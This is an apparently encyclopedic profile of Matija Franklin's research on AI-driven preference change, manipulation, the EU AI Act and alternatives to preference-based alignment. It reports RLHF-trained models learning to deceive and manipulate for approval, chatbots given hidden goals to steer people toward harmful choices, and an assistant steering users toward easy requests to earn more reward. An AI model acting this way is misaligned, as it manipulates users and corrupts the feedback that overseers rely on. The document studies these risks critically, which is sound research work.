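# Matija Franklin on preference change, manipulation and the limits of preference-based alignment

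## How AI systems change the preferences they learn

Matija Franklin is a cognitive scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems influence their users. He came to the subject from behavioural science. An early profile in the magazine *Behavioral Scientist* describes him as a psychology graduate student at Cambridge working on decision-making and nudges, which are changes to the setting of a choice that alter what people choose without removing any option. He did his doctoral research at the Causal Cognition Lab of University College London (UCL), where he also studied how people assign blame to machines, as in Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues' *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (2024). Alongside his research, he wrote on AI policy for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

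Franklin moved to Google DeepMind, probably in the first half of 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) listed him at UCL in February, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) listed him at DeepMind in June. His profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a research scientist in the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team. Nearly all his papers have co-authors.

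In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Franklin explains why he counts manipulation among the existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects. A system that builds trust, personalises its messages or exploits a cognitive bias may look harmless in one conversation. He argues that across a whole society the same techniques could wear down people's autonomy and skew collective decisions, perhaps irreversibly, even if no one means harm. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, but his earlier papers describe a mechanism by which small influences could add up.

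### Revealed and stated preferences

Alignment means making an AI system act reliably in line with human values or agreed standards. Levine and colleagues distinguish the technical problem of which training methods to use from the normative problem of what to align the system with. Preferences are involved in both, since developers train systems on data about what people prefer, and many also treat satisfying preferences as the goal.

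Nobody can observe a preference directly. Economists often infer it from what a person chooses and call the result a revealed preference. The alternative is to ask the person, which gives a stated preference. Neither is fully reliable. People can only choose from what is on offer, and they sometimes choose badly by their own standards. Their answers to questions vary with the wording and with their willingness to be honest.

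Recommender systems, such as those on music and video platforms, predict what a user will choose and select content accordingly. They rely mostly on revealed preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the industry has largely abandoned user ratings because past behaviour is a better predictor of what users will do. Chatbot developers rely more on expressed judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly.

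What people click on can differ greatly from what they want. In *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a post for the OECD, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) point out that a recovering alcoholic does not want offers of drink. They accuse platforms of sleight of hand for calling behavioural tendencies "preferences". Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has since made a similar distinction in *Understanding Online Choices, Preferences, and Welfare* (2024), which treats choices, preferences and welfare as separate because platforms shape what users do. Franklin and his co-authors go further, arguing that poor measurement is only part of the problem because measuring preferences also changes them.

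### The feedback loop

Franklin and Hal Ashton, also at UCL, first made the argument in a workshop paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022). They started from a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a recommendation algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its reward. They break the process into steps. A system infers a preference from what a user does and changes what it shows to match. The new selection changes what the user does next, if only because users can't click on items they aren't shown. Finally, what people do affects what they come to like. Ashton and Franklin argue that designers accept that their systems change behaviour but overlook this last step.

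To see how far the loop can go, suppose that a user offered one article on politics and one on cooking picks politics 55% of the time. The system's best guess is politics, so it shows only politics. Suppose each round of this closes a tenth of the gap between the user's current rate and 100%. If offered both again, the user would pick politics 59.5% of the time after one round, 100 − 45 × 0.9ⁿ per cent of the time after *n* rounds, and about 84% of the time after ten. The system guesses politics throughout, so its accuracy in predicting the user's choice between the two rises from 55% to 84% entirely because the user has changed.

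Now take a second user, who favoured politics 84% of the time from the beginning but whom the system at first misjudged. Both users end with the same preference, and the platform's accuracy figures rise in both cases. The system's ordinary records cannot show whether it learned a user's preference or changed it, especially if they contain only politics articles and so reveal little about how the user feels about cooking. But Ashton and Franklin go too far when they conclude that it becomes "impossible to know" whether the system is doing a good job or has altered its users until it appears to, because an operator could collect other evidence. If the operator sometimes offered both articles, from the first day, the first user's rate of choosing politics would climb while the second user's stayed flat. To learn whether the recommender caused the climb, the operator would also need a group of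 similar users who did without it.

The system in the example can change users' preferences without aiming to. It shows the article the user is more likely to click, and the drift follows. Ashton and Franklin describe two familiar biases that combine to produce this effect. Popular items are recommended more often and so become more popular, and people tend to like what they see often. As a result, users become more alike and easier to predict. The worry is stronger for systems trained to increase engagement over a long period. If a changed user clicks more next month, training will favour the pattern of recommendations that produces the change, even if no engineer intended it.

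The loop can also arise outside recommenders. Franklin and Ashton's *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) applies the argument to social robots that adapt to their owners. A forum post, *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, describes a cooking robot that learns its goal from a person's requests. If it can persuade the person to ask for toast, it no longer has to bake cakes. RLHF has the same weakness, because a model can meet its objective by changing the person whose approval it is trained to earn. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, the AI researcher Micah Carroll described language models that learned extreme forms of deception and manipulation when trained simply to get a thumbs-up. In one case, a model planned to present a harmful habit as a necessary evil and leave out its bad consequences.

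### How much of this happens to people

Research on people supports the separate links of the loop. Ashton and Franklin cite a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked participants for their views and then secretly altered the record. Participants often shifted their views to match the false version. Although the experiment did not involve a recommender, it is good evidence that people use their past behaviour, or what they believe it was, as a guide to what they think.

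The early papers rely on simulation to show the loop as a whole. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, credit Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) and Jiang and colleagues (2019) with showing "in simulation" that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. But a simulated user changes as the programmer has decided, just as the user in the example above moved by a tenth of the gap because we stipulated it. Simulations can show what would follow if people drifted that way, but not how fast real people drift or whether they drift back when they close the app. Franklin and colleagues also credit a study of YouTube by Alfano and colleagues (2020) with finding that such a system will recommend extremist content to keep users engaged. This finding concerns what the system recommends,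 and viewers may watch something without coming to like it.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) provides later evidence from people talking to chatbots. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the hidden objective of steering each participant towards a particular harmful option and away from the best one. The instructions offered the model 100 points for the hidden target, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best. The model also received the participant's personality traits, and one version received a catalogue of manipulation strategies from psychology. The researchers concluded that people's decisions are susceptible to this kind of manipulation. But these agents were told to manipulate people, whereas the feedback loop is supposed to work without such instructions. A choice made after talking to a chatbot also may not reflect any lasting change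 in what the person likes.

A direct test of the loop would assign users at random to different recommenders, keep them on those recommenders for months, and then measure what they like away from the platform. Franklin and colleagues note that platforms are best placed to run such studies, since they hold the data and can change an interface quickly. They add that anything amounting to a behavioural experiment needs ethical and legal safeguards, even inside a company.

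### A proposed science of preference

In 2022, Franklin, Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong named the missing research "Preference Science". It would bring together psychology, computer science, economics, philosophy and law to study how preferences change, and would treat preference as the main thing to measure instead of a by-product of behaviour.

Franklin and colleagues propose defining a preference as any mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking for something, whether the process is conscious and reflective or unconscious and automatic. In decision theory, a preference is a ranking of options, such as tea above coffee. The broader definition includes rankings but also desires, habits, emotional reactions, attitudes, intentions and goals. Franklin and colleagues chose it because a definition limited to considered rankings would leave out a system's influence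 on someone's habits and moods.

The wide definition leaves no single thing to measure. Suppose that a month of political videos leaves a person with a stronger habit of watching them and a lower opinion of them. Under this definition, the person's preference for political videos has gone both up and down. Even two measures of plain liking may disagree, because, as Franklin and his co-authors note, people judge an object differently when they rate it alone and when they compare it with another. Ashton and Franklin later conceded that the term is "unconscionably vague", that researchers often use it for beliefs as well, and that finer definitions were still needed. The definition works as a description of a field, but anyone running an experiment would have to pick a narrower quantity and defend the choice.

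A narrower definition would not remove every difficulty. Franklin and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who proved that an observer cannot infer both what a person wants and how rational they are from behaviour alone, without assumptions about how people ought to choose. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning may love them or may be bad at stopping. The behaviour is the same in both cases, and a recommender that assumes the person loves the videos will serve more of them.

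The other half of the proposal is a causal diagram with four parts: preference, behaviour, capability and choice architecture. Capability covers a person's mental and physical skills. Choice architecture is the physical and social setting in which a person chooses, including how options are presented, and it is the part that a recommender controls. It affects the other three. Capability also affects preference, because people tend to like what they find easy. Behaviour and each of the other parts affect each other. People act on their preferences and acquire new ones by acting, they become more skilled with practice, and they alter the settings they live in.

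The diagram shows that a system can change a preference by more than one route. A platform that fills a user's screen with recipes may produce a taste for cooking through familiarity alone. It may also get the user to cook, and they may enjoy cooking more as they get better at it. Franklin had earlier worked on the difference between nudges, which alter the setting, and "boosts", which build a person's skills, and the second route looks much more like a boost. The diagram, which its authors call preliminary, has an arrow from behaviour to preference, but it gives no figure to replace the invented tenth and doesn't indicate which route matters most.

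### Welcome and unwelcome changes

A change of preference is not in itself an injury. People take courses in order to enjoy opera, and they are grateful to friends who introduced them to hill-walking. To separate these cases from the bad ones, Franklin and his co-authors turn to meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin set out the possibilities in a four-way table:

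| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having that preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Dislikes having that preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise may also dislike that about himself, whereas in righteous hatred a person approves of their own dislike. A recommender that learns from clicks cannot distinguish guilty pleasures from enjoyment that users approve of, since both kinds of user press play.

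Ashton and Franklin also distinguish how people feel about their current preferences from what they want to prefer in the future. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A person with a guilty pleasure may have no such wish to change, since someone can be a little ashamed of a taste and still intend to keep it. A system that rid everyone of their guilty pleasures would therefore also be overstepping.

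Ashton and Franklin give stability as one reason why a second-order preference should have authority over a first-order one. A fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what someone wants for lunch, but it will hardly change their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might. Franklin and colleagues give a more philosophical reason. Many theories hold that serving people's interests means respecting the preferences they would have after calm reflection with full information. But some people feel that their true preferences come out in the heat of the moment, so the demand for calm is itself a meta-preference that not everyone shares. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they offer no rule for weighing the two.

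People also care how their preferences change. Franklin and colleagues use the term preference-change preference for a preference about how one's preferences are formed or altered. For example, a man who wanted to enjoy jazz might be glad that he now does, but still object if he learned that his music service had been quietly adding it to his playlists to change his taste. Most people welcome changes that come from learning or deliberate self-improvement, and object to manipulation. Manipulation needs a definition before a law such as the EU's AI Act can prohibit it.

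### Technical remedies and the case for asking

Ashton and Franklin discuss three methods that computer scientists had already proposed to stop recommenders from changing their users' preferences. Everitt and colleagues (2021) would have the system serve each user according to the preferences that user would have had without ever using it. In the earlier example, the system would keep catering to someone who picks politics 55% of the time and would gain nothing by raising that figure. Carroll and colleagues (2022) would let preferences change but penalise "unnatural" shifts, where a natural shift is the one a user would undergo if shown a random selection. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) trace the causal path by which the system could benefit from changing a preference, and prevent the algorithm from using that path to achieve its objective.

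Ashton and Franklin object that none of these methods considers whether the user welcomes the change. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it," they write. The objection applies most strongly to the first method. If a man who hates mushrooms learns to love them through a recipe site, a system that caters to the preferences he would have had without it will still not show him mushroom recipes. The second method would penalise the site for changing his taste, unless random recipes would have changed it too. The objection is weaker against the third method, which removes the system's incentive to change people on purpose and leaves them free to change, though they may still drift in directions they dislike. Removing an incentive to manipulate has some value even when the method cannot tell good changes from bad, and Ashton and Franklin give this too little credit.

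They propose that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user's preferences could tell the user beforehand and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers what a film contains. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. A user could then confirm or reject an inferred taste for 1970s musicals, and if they reject it, the system can treat the evening they spent watching one as an anomaly.

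The first half of the proposal would be hard to carry out. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that film classifiers describe what is in a film and don't predict how it will affect a given viewer. A science of preference would have to supply such predictions, and it did not exist when they wrote. The loop also changes preferences in small steps. In the example, the largest single step is 4.5 percentage points, which few people would bother to refuse, but ten steps add up to 29. It is also unclear whether users would answer. Only about a quarter of social media users say they have ever used platforms' existing controls for sensitive content, according to Ofcom figures cited in *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice*, and the barriers include complex settings and a perceived lack of time. Showing users an inferred taste and letting them correct it is far easier,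 because it doesn't require predicting how they will change.

A system that always asked for consent could still manipulate. Ashton and Franklin concede that it might influence the user's meta-preferences first, so that the user comes to approve of the change and sincerely consents. They do not know how easy this would be and leave it for further study. Appealing to higher-level preferences does not obviously help, since Ashton and Franklin allow for meta-preferences at any level and a system might influence those too. A user's objection to the method of influence is a somewhat more reliable guide, because it holds even when the user is pleased with the result. To act on it, however, a designer or regulator needs a way to tell manipulation from the ordinary influence that people and machines exert all the time.

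## Where influence becomes manipulation, and what the law should prohibit

In their policy paper *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) define an AI system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, and does so intentionally and covertly. They quote this definition from an early version of *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which Hal Ashton co-wrote and Franklin commented on. The published version adds harm as a fourth element and offers no single definition, because researchers still disagree about what a definition should include.

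### Incentive, intent and covertness

A system has an incentive to change people if changing them would raise the reward it receives in training. One way to check for this incentive is to draw the training process as a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. A recommender rewarded for long-term engagement has much more of this incentive than one rewarded only for the next click. But the system may never learn to act on an incentive, so finding one does not show that it manipulates anyone.

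Intent separates systems that reliably act on such an incentive from those that influence people by chance. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning towards an objective, and they make no claim about whether it has a mind. Under Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to verify in a language model because its expectations about the world are not open to inspection.

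Another way to test for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. Suppose a chatbot keeps people online by making them feel guilty about leaving. Researchers could test it with users who leave when they feel guilty but stay when flattered. A chatbot that intended to keep people online would switch to flattery, while one that had merely picked up a phrase would not.

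Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It matters because people can't consent to influence they don't notice, and may fail to resist it. It is also the weakest part of the definition, as three cases show.

A companion app might tell a departing user how lonely the app will be. The user can see exactly what the app is doing and may stay anyway. Most people would call this manipulation, but a definition that requires covertness excludes it. Carroll and colleagues would classify influence as coercion if the person notices it and does not accept it. But the example doesn't fit the account of coercion they cite, in which the coercer leaves the victim only one acceptable option, because this user can still close the app.

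People can learn from a clear label on a personalised advert that someone is trying to sell them something, but not that the system chose this evening because they tend to spend more when tired. Whether the advert is covert depends on how much a person has to know for it not to be, and Carroll and colleagues found no answer that would hold in every context. If people had to understand how the system works, almost every modern AI system would be covert, since even its designers don't fully understand it.

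The third case is the recommender whose users drift towards politics because it keeps showing them politics. If it only predicts the next click, it does not foresee the drift, so it does not intend it. The definition therefore leaves out the accidental preference change that Franklin and Ashton started from. A recommender that learned to produce the same drift because the drift raised engagement over a year could count as manipulative, though the user might notice no difference. Carroll and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a company can keep retraining and adjusting a short-sighted system according to what raises profit, and so push it towards long-term manipulation that no single version of the system planned.

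In 2022 Ashton and Franklin argued that manipulation need not be hidden. The 2023 policy paper cites guilt trips as a difficulty but keeps covertness as a "good proxy measure", on the grounds that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation. That proxy may be good enough to decide which systems to investigate, but anyone enforcing a prohibition has to decide individual cases, and the paper doesn't specify what should replace the proxy when it fails.

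### Harmful process and harmful outcome

Franklin and nineteen co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls an output manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. This definition requires neither intent nor covertness, and the guilt trip would usually meet it. Franklin also contributed to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), which warns that fluent, highly personalised assistants leave users open to inappropriate influence.

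El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm caused by how a system persuades from harm caused by the outcome. A chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting by inventing a diagnosis damages the smoker's ability to decide, even though the smoker is healthier for it. A chatbot that gives sound reasons for a better diet does no harm in how it persuades, but the user may still develop an eating disorder. Personalisation does little harm to the process by itself, because honest persuasion also involves fitting good reasons to the listener, but it makes manipulative tactics more effective.

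El-Sayed and colleagues recommend that developers pay more attention to process. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can check a model's output for manipulative tactics before release. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect process harms to lead to harmful outcomes, because people whose judgment has been impaired make worse choices. Later experiments at DeepMind give some reason to doubt how closely process harms and harmful outcomes are linked.

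### What Franklin and his co-authors asked for

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists the practices the Act prohibits outright, makes harm a condition of its ban on manipulation. On manipulation, the European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only "subliminal" techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argued in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* that this was too narrow. They wanted lawmakers to take account of preference change and of the psychological differences that make some people easier to influence. They also wanted harm to include wasted time and the loss of an "un-manipulated opinion".

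In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the practices banned by the EU's draft AI Act. Parliament's draft did not define these terms, and Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman responded with definitions and amendments. The table compares their requests with the Act the EU adopted in 2024.

| Request in 2023 | The Act as adopted |
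|---|---|
| Cover preferences as well as behaviour | Covers behaviour only |
| Replace "personality traits" with "psychological traits" | Uses neither term in the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which covers age, disability and social or economic situation |
| Define deception | No definition |
| Define an informed decision | No definition |
| Distinguish exploiting individuals from exploiting groups | The same rule for both |
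| Limit the therapeutic exemption to regulated digital therapies | No exemption in Article 5, but the preamble protects lawful medical treatment |

Franklin and colleagues argue that the law should cover preferences because a system may distort a preference now and so cause harmful behaviour much later. For example, an investment app might spend a year showing a student stories about lucky gamblers. The student has no money and buys nothing, but five years later inherits some, puts it all into a single risky share and loses it. A regulator who looked only at behaviour during the first year would have found nothing wrong.

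The difficulty is mostly one of proof. Article 5 sets no limit on how soon the harmful decision must follow, so it could in principle cover the later purchase, but it would be very hard to prove that the app led to it. A ban on distorting preferences would let a regulator act in the first year, before the loss, but the regulator would need to measure the student's taste for risk and show that the app had distorted it.

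The authors' broad definition of a preference makes this harder, because nearly all advertising aims to change preferences in that sense. Their paper proposes banning systems that "purposefully and materially" distort preferences. Their shorter post for the OECD, *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens* (2023), would also require that significant harm be likely. That limit is sensible, but it requires the regulator to predict the harm years ahead.

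The request about personality has a stronger practical case. Psychologists disagree about whether personality has five main dimensions or six, and a law based on one model would miss other exploitable traits, such as suggestibility. Franklin and colleagues therefore proposed protecting all "relatively stable" psychological characteristics, whether measured directly or inferred from data. The word "stable" is a problem because they concede that one of their examples, susceptibility to nudges, is less stable than the others. Lawmakers removed personality traits from the provision. An app that singles out anxious people may still break the general ban on manipulative techniques, but the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects them only if their anxiety amounts to a disability or they fall into one of its other categories.

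Their definition of an informed decision has more serious problems. It requires "full comprehension" of the relevant information, the possible outcomes and the alternatives, which few people have when they take out a mortgage or agree to surgery. El-Sayed and colleagues, including Franklin, cite research suggesting that under uncertainty people often decide better by using experience and simple rules than by lengthy analysis. If hardly any decisions meet the standard, a court can't use it to tell which ones a system has impaired.

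The definition is also circular. It counts a decision as informed only if no manipulative techniques were used, while the Act prohibits those techniques only if they impair informed decisions. Any manipulative technique would therefore meet the Act's condition automatically, making the condition redundant. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by asking whether the system left people less able to judge than they would have been without it. The Act's phrase "appreciably impairing" already suggests this comparison. The proposal also includes telling people how far a system may be influencing their choice, and this part would work without the rest.

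Franklin and colleagues separated the exploitation of individuals from the exploitation of groups because the two need different safeguards. A company usually needs intimate data about a person to exploit them, so privacy rules and consent can help. But it can exploit a group using only a tendency that many members share, such as a strong dislike of losses. They recommend transparency and checks for discrimination to protect groups.

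Franklin and his co-authors feared that companies would escape the ban by writing "therapeutic purposes" into their terms of service. They wanted the exemption for therapy to cover only digital therapies regulated by the European Medicines Agency, though they admitted that the agency had no harmonised procedure for approving them. The final preamble refers instead to medical standards and applicable law, which closes much of the loophole without the licensing scheme they wanted.

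### The law in force and the question of influence

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 (Spinhoven 2025, *A closer look at the EU AI Act*). That month the Commission published non-binding guidelines on interpreting them. The guidelines supply some of what the Act lacks, including a description of deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information in ways that undermine people's autonomy. According to the legal newsletter *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act*, they do not treat personalised advertising as prohibited in itself. The newsletter describes a checkout page that increases the pressure when it detects hesitation as much closer to being prohibited. The labelled advert is therefore probably lawful unless it substantially distorts what people do and is likely to cause them significant harm.

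Nothing in the adopted text shows that Franklin and his co-authors influenced it. The extension beyond subliminal techniques, which they had called for in 2022, best matches their work. But Parliament proposed that wording before the 2023 paper appeared, and others had asked for something similar. In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* recommended dropping the restriction to subliminal techniques and adding harm to society. Franklin and his co-authors did not get what they wanted on preferences and psychological traits, the requests most distinctive of his work.

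### Experiments on people

Two experiments suggest that chatbots can influence people, at least for the length of a conversation. One is *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, the study in which researchers offered GPT-4o points for steering people towards a harmful choice. Its 233 participants considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. The researchers randomly assigned them to a neutral assistant, a manipulative one, or a manipulative one with a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

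In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would narrow the financial gap from 33 points to about 27, still a large effect.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched, but it may have made the assistant's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the assistant with the list mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the one without it. This suggests that covertness is not a close guide to manipulative effect, since people switched about as often with the more conspicuous assistant.

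DeepMind's much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), used Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Franklin's connection to it is through the 2024 paper, which supplied the definition of manipulation and the eight tactics the researchers looked for, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. He is not an author, and the acknowledgements do not mention him.

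Participants gave a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then read one-sided information cards. Others talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive, and the rest talked to one told to use manipulative tactics. The table shows the share of people who opposed the promoted position at first and agreed with it by the end, calculated from the paper's counts.

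| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On investments and policy, conversation clearly persuaded people more than cards did. Instructing the chatbot to manipulate added little on those topics but made a difference on supplements, where the cards were unusually persuasive and participants found the chatbot repetitive. The effects on action were smaller. On investments, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. On policy, the chatbots produced more petition signatures but no clear rise in donations. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

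The policy experiments also bear on the claim that a harmful process tends to produce harmful outcomes. The chatbot told to manipulate used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the one with only a hidden goal, but the two changed people's minds at similar rates. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, though this correlation was exploratory and may only mean that the model used them on people who were harder to persuade. A developer who counts manipulative tactics therefore can't assume that a lower count means less influence, though the tactics are worth reducing for their own sake.

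The experiment also cannot show how much of the influence was manipulation. Both chatbots had hidden goals and both were compared with cards, so no group talked to a chatbot that argued honestly and openly for one side. Part of the effect may come from being able to ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge the problem by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy".

King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind tests models with this method and has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. She also cautions that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Laboratory results are especially limited as evidence for Article 5, which requires actual or likely significant harm, because no ethics committee would let researchers cause such harm on purpose.

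Both studies measured beliefs, ratings and choices straight after the conversation, so they did not test whether anyone's preferences changed permanently, and the delayed-harm argument remains untested. Both teams explained the manipulation to participants as soon as the experiment ended, which may have undone its effects, so contacting the same people six months later would not be enough. To find out how long the influence lasts, researchers would have to leave people deceived for months, or study systems that companies already run.

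## The case against using preferences as the target of alignment

Laws against manipulation limit what AI systems may do to people, but leave open what the systems should aim at. The usual answer is to satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that answer. Franklin and Hal Ashton are the other two authors. They call the view they attack the preferentist approach and divide it into four theses:

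- People's behaviour is, roughly, an attempt to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted value of outcomes on a single scale, and AI systems should meet the same standard.
- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

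Most alignment methods assume at least two of these. The paper discusses many topics briefly, and its authors say they want to open up research on alternatives rather than settle any one thesis.

### Values without a common scale

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often assume that people choose well but with some random error. In the most common model, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of *c*). When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows, they pick the best option more reliably. A machine that observes enough choices can then infer the utilities.

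Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a utility records how much someone favours an option but not why. Their example is a person who can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, yet the two need not be equally good. If they were, a £100 moving grant would make the person prefer to move, and it probably wouldn't. No utility function can describe such a person, because if staying and moving have the same utility, moving with an extra £100 must have more.

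They propose modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. The person first evaluates the options by each value separately, so that staying is better for freedom and moving is better for security. The person then tries to commensurate the values, or weigh them against each other in the circumstances. A parent with a sick child might put security first, while someone else might find no weighting they could defend and leave the options unranked. Finally, the person decides, using whatever ranking results. On this account, people construct their preferences from reasons. An assistant that knew only the parent's preference could not tell whether that preference would change once the child recovered.

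A defender of utility functions can answer that the person does eventually stay or go, and that the hesitation may only be uncertainty about a ranking that exists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical work that found real gaps in people's preferences. But they accept utility functions as approximations for narrow decisions such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality. Their argument is therefore much stronger for an AI system that advises people on where to live than for one that orders their shopping. Their own model is harder to fit to data because a machine has to learn the separate values as well as the weighting, and they doubt that choices alone contain enough information. They suggest taking a rough understanding of concepts such as helpfulness from language models.

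### Gaps in a rational agent's preferences

Even if human values leave gaps, a fully rational machine might have to fill them. The best-known reason for thinking so is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can rank any two prospects or call them equal. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Continuity means that its preferences don't jump suddenly as probabilities change. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into both options doesn't reverse its preference between them.

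Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with a sure loss. Suppose an agent owns A and cannot rank B against either A or A−, which is A minus £10. The agent may swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A, and then swap B for A−, since it doesn't prefer B. It has lost £10 through two trades that its preferences allowed.

Thornley (2023) replied that the agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after giving up A, it refuses A−. Petersen (2023) formalized this idea as a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

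The rule conflicts with a principle Gustafsson defends, that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead. Under the rule, two agents who both hold B may respond differently to an offer of A−, because only one of them once held A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the principle, and they seem right, since remembering what one gave up is not irrational. But an agent that has swapped A for B then refuses A− as if it preferred B, though it supposedly cannot rank the two. Over thousands of choices, such refusals might close many of the gaps in the agent's preferences that its designers wanted to keep.

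Some of their other arguments don't depend on money pumps. Many utility functions would take an impractical amount of computation to maximise exactly. Almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function, so we can predict little about what an advanced AI system would do just from knowing that it maximises one. Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which basic preferences are worth having. A decision theorist may fairly answer that it isn't meant to, but then developers need some other basis for deciding which preferences an AI system should serve.

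### Steering users towards easy requests

An assistant that serves someone for years has to handle changes in what that person wants. When people change their minds because they have learned something, the assistant can aim at what they would want if they were fully informed. That approach doesn't help when someone has adopted a new way of life or come to accept oppressive conditions, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones.

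An engineer might try to avoid the problem by letting the reward depend on context. The reward is then R(s, c), where s is the state of the world and c is the context, such as the user's current instruction. The user can change c at any time, and the system will pursue the new task. But a system that plans across *T* steps adds up its rewards:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Suppose that a system earns 3 points for each easy request and 1 for each hard one. Ten requests split evenly between the two earn 20 points, but the system can earn 30 if it steers the user into making only easy ones. It might do this by responding slowly to hard requests and pleasantly to easy ones. The engineer wanted the user to choose the context, but this scoring gives the system an incentive to influence that choice.

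Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest leaving the contexts unranked. The system would compare two courses of events only if the same contexts occurred in both at the same times. Given five easy and five hard requests, it would prefer completing all ten to completing nine. It would neither prefer completing those ten to completing ten easy requests, or the reverse, nor treat the two outcomes as equally good. A small extra benefit from steering would therefore not make it prefer steering, just as £100 did not settle the emigrant's choice. The idea builds on Thornley's work on systems that neither seek nor resist being shut down.

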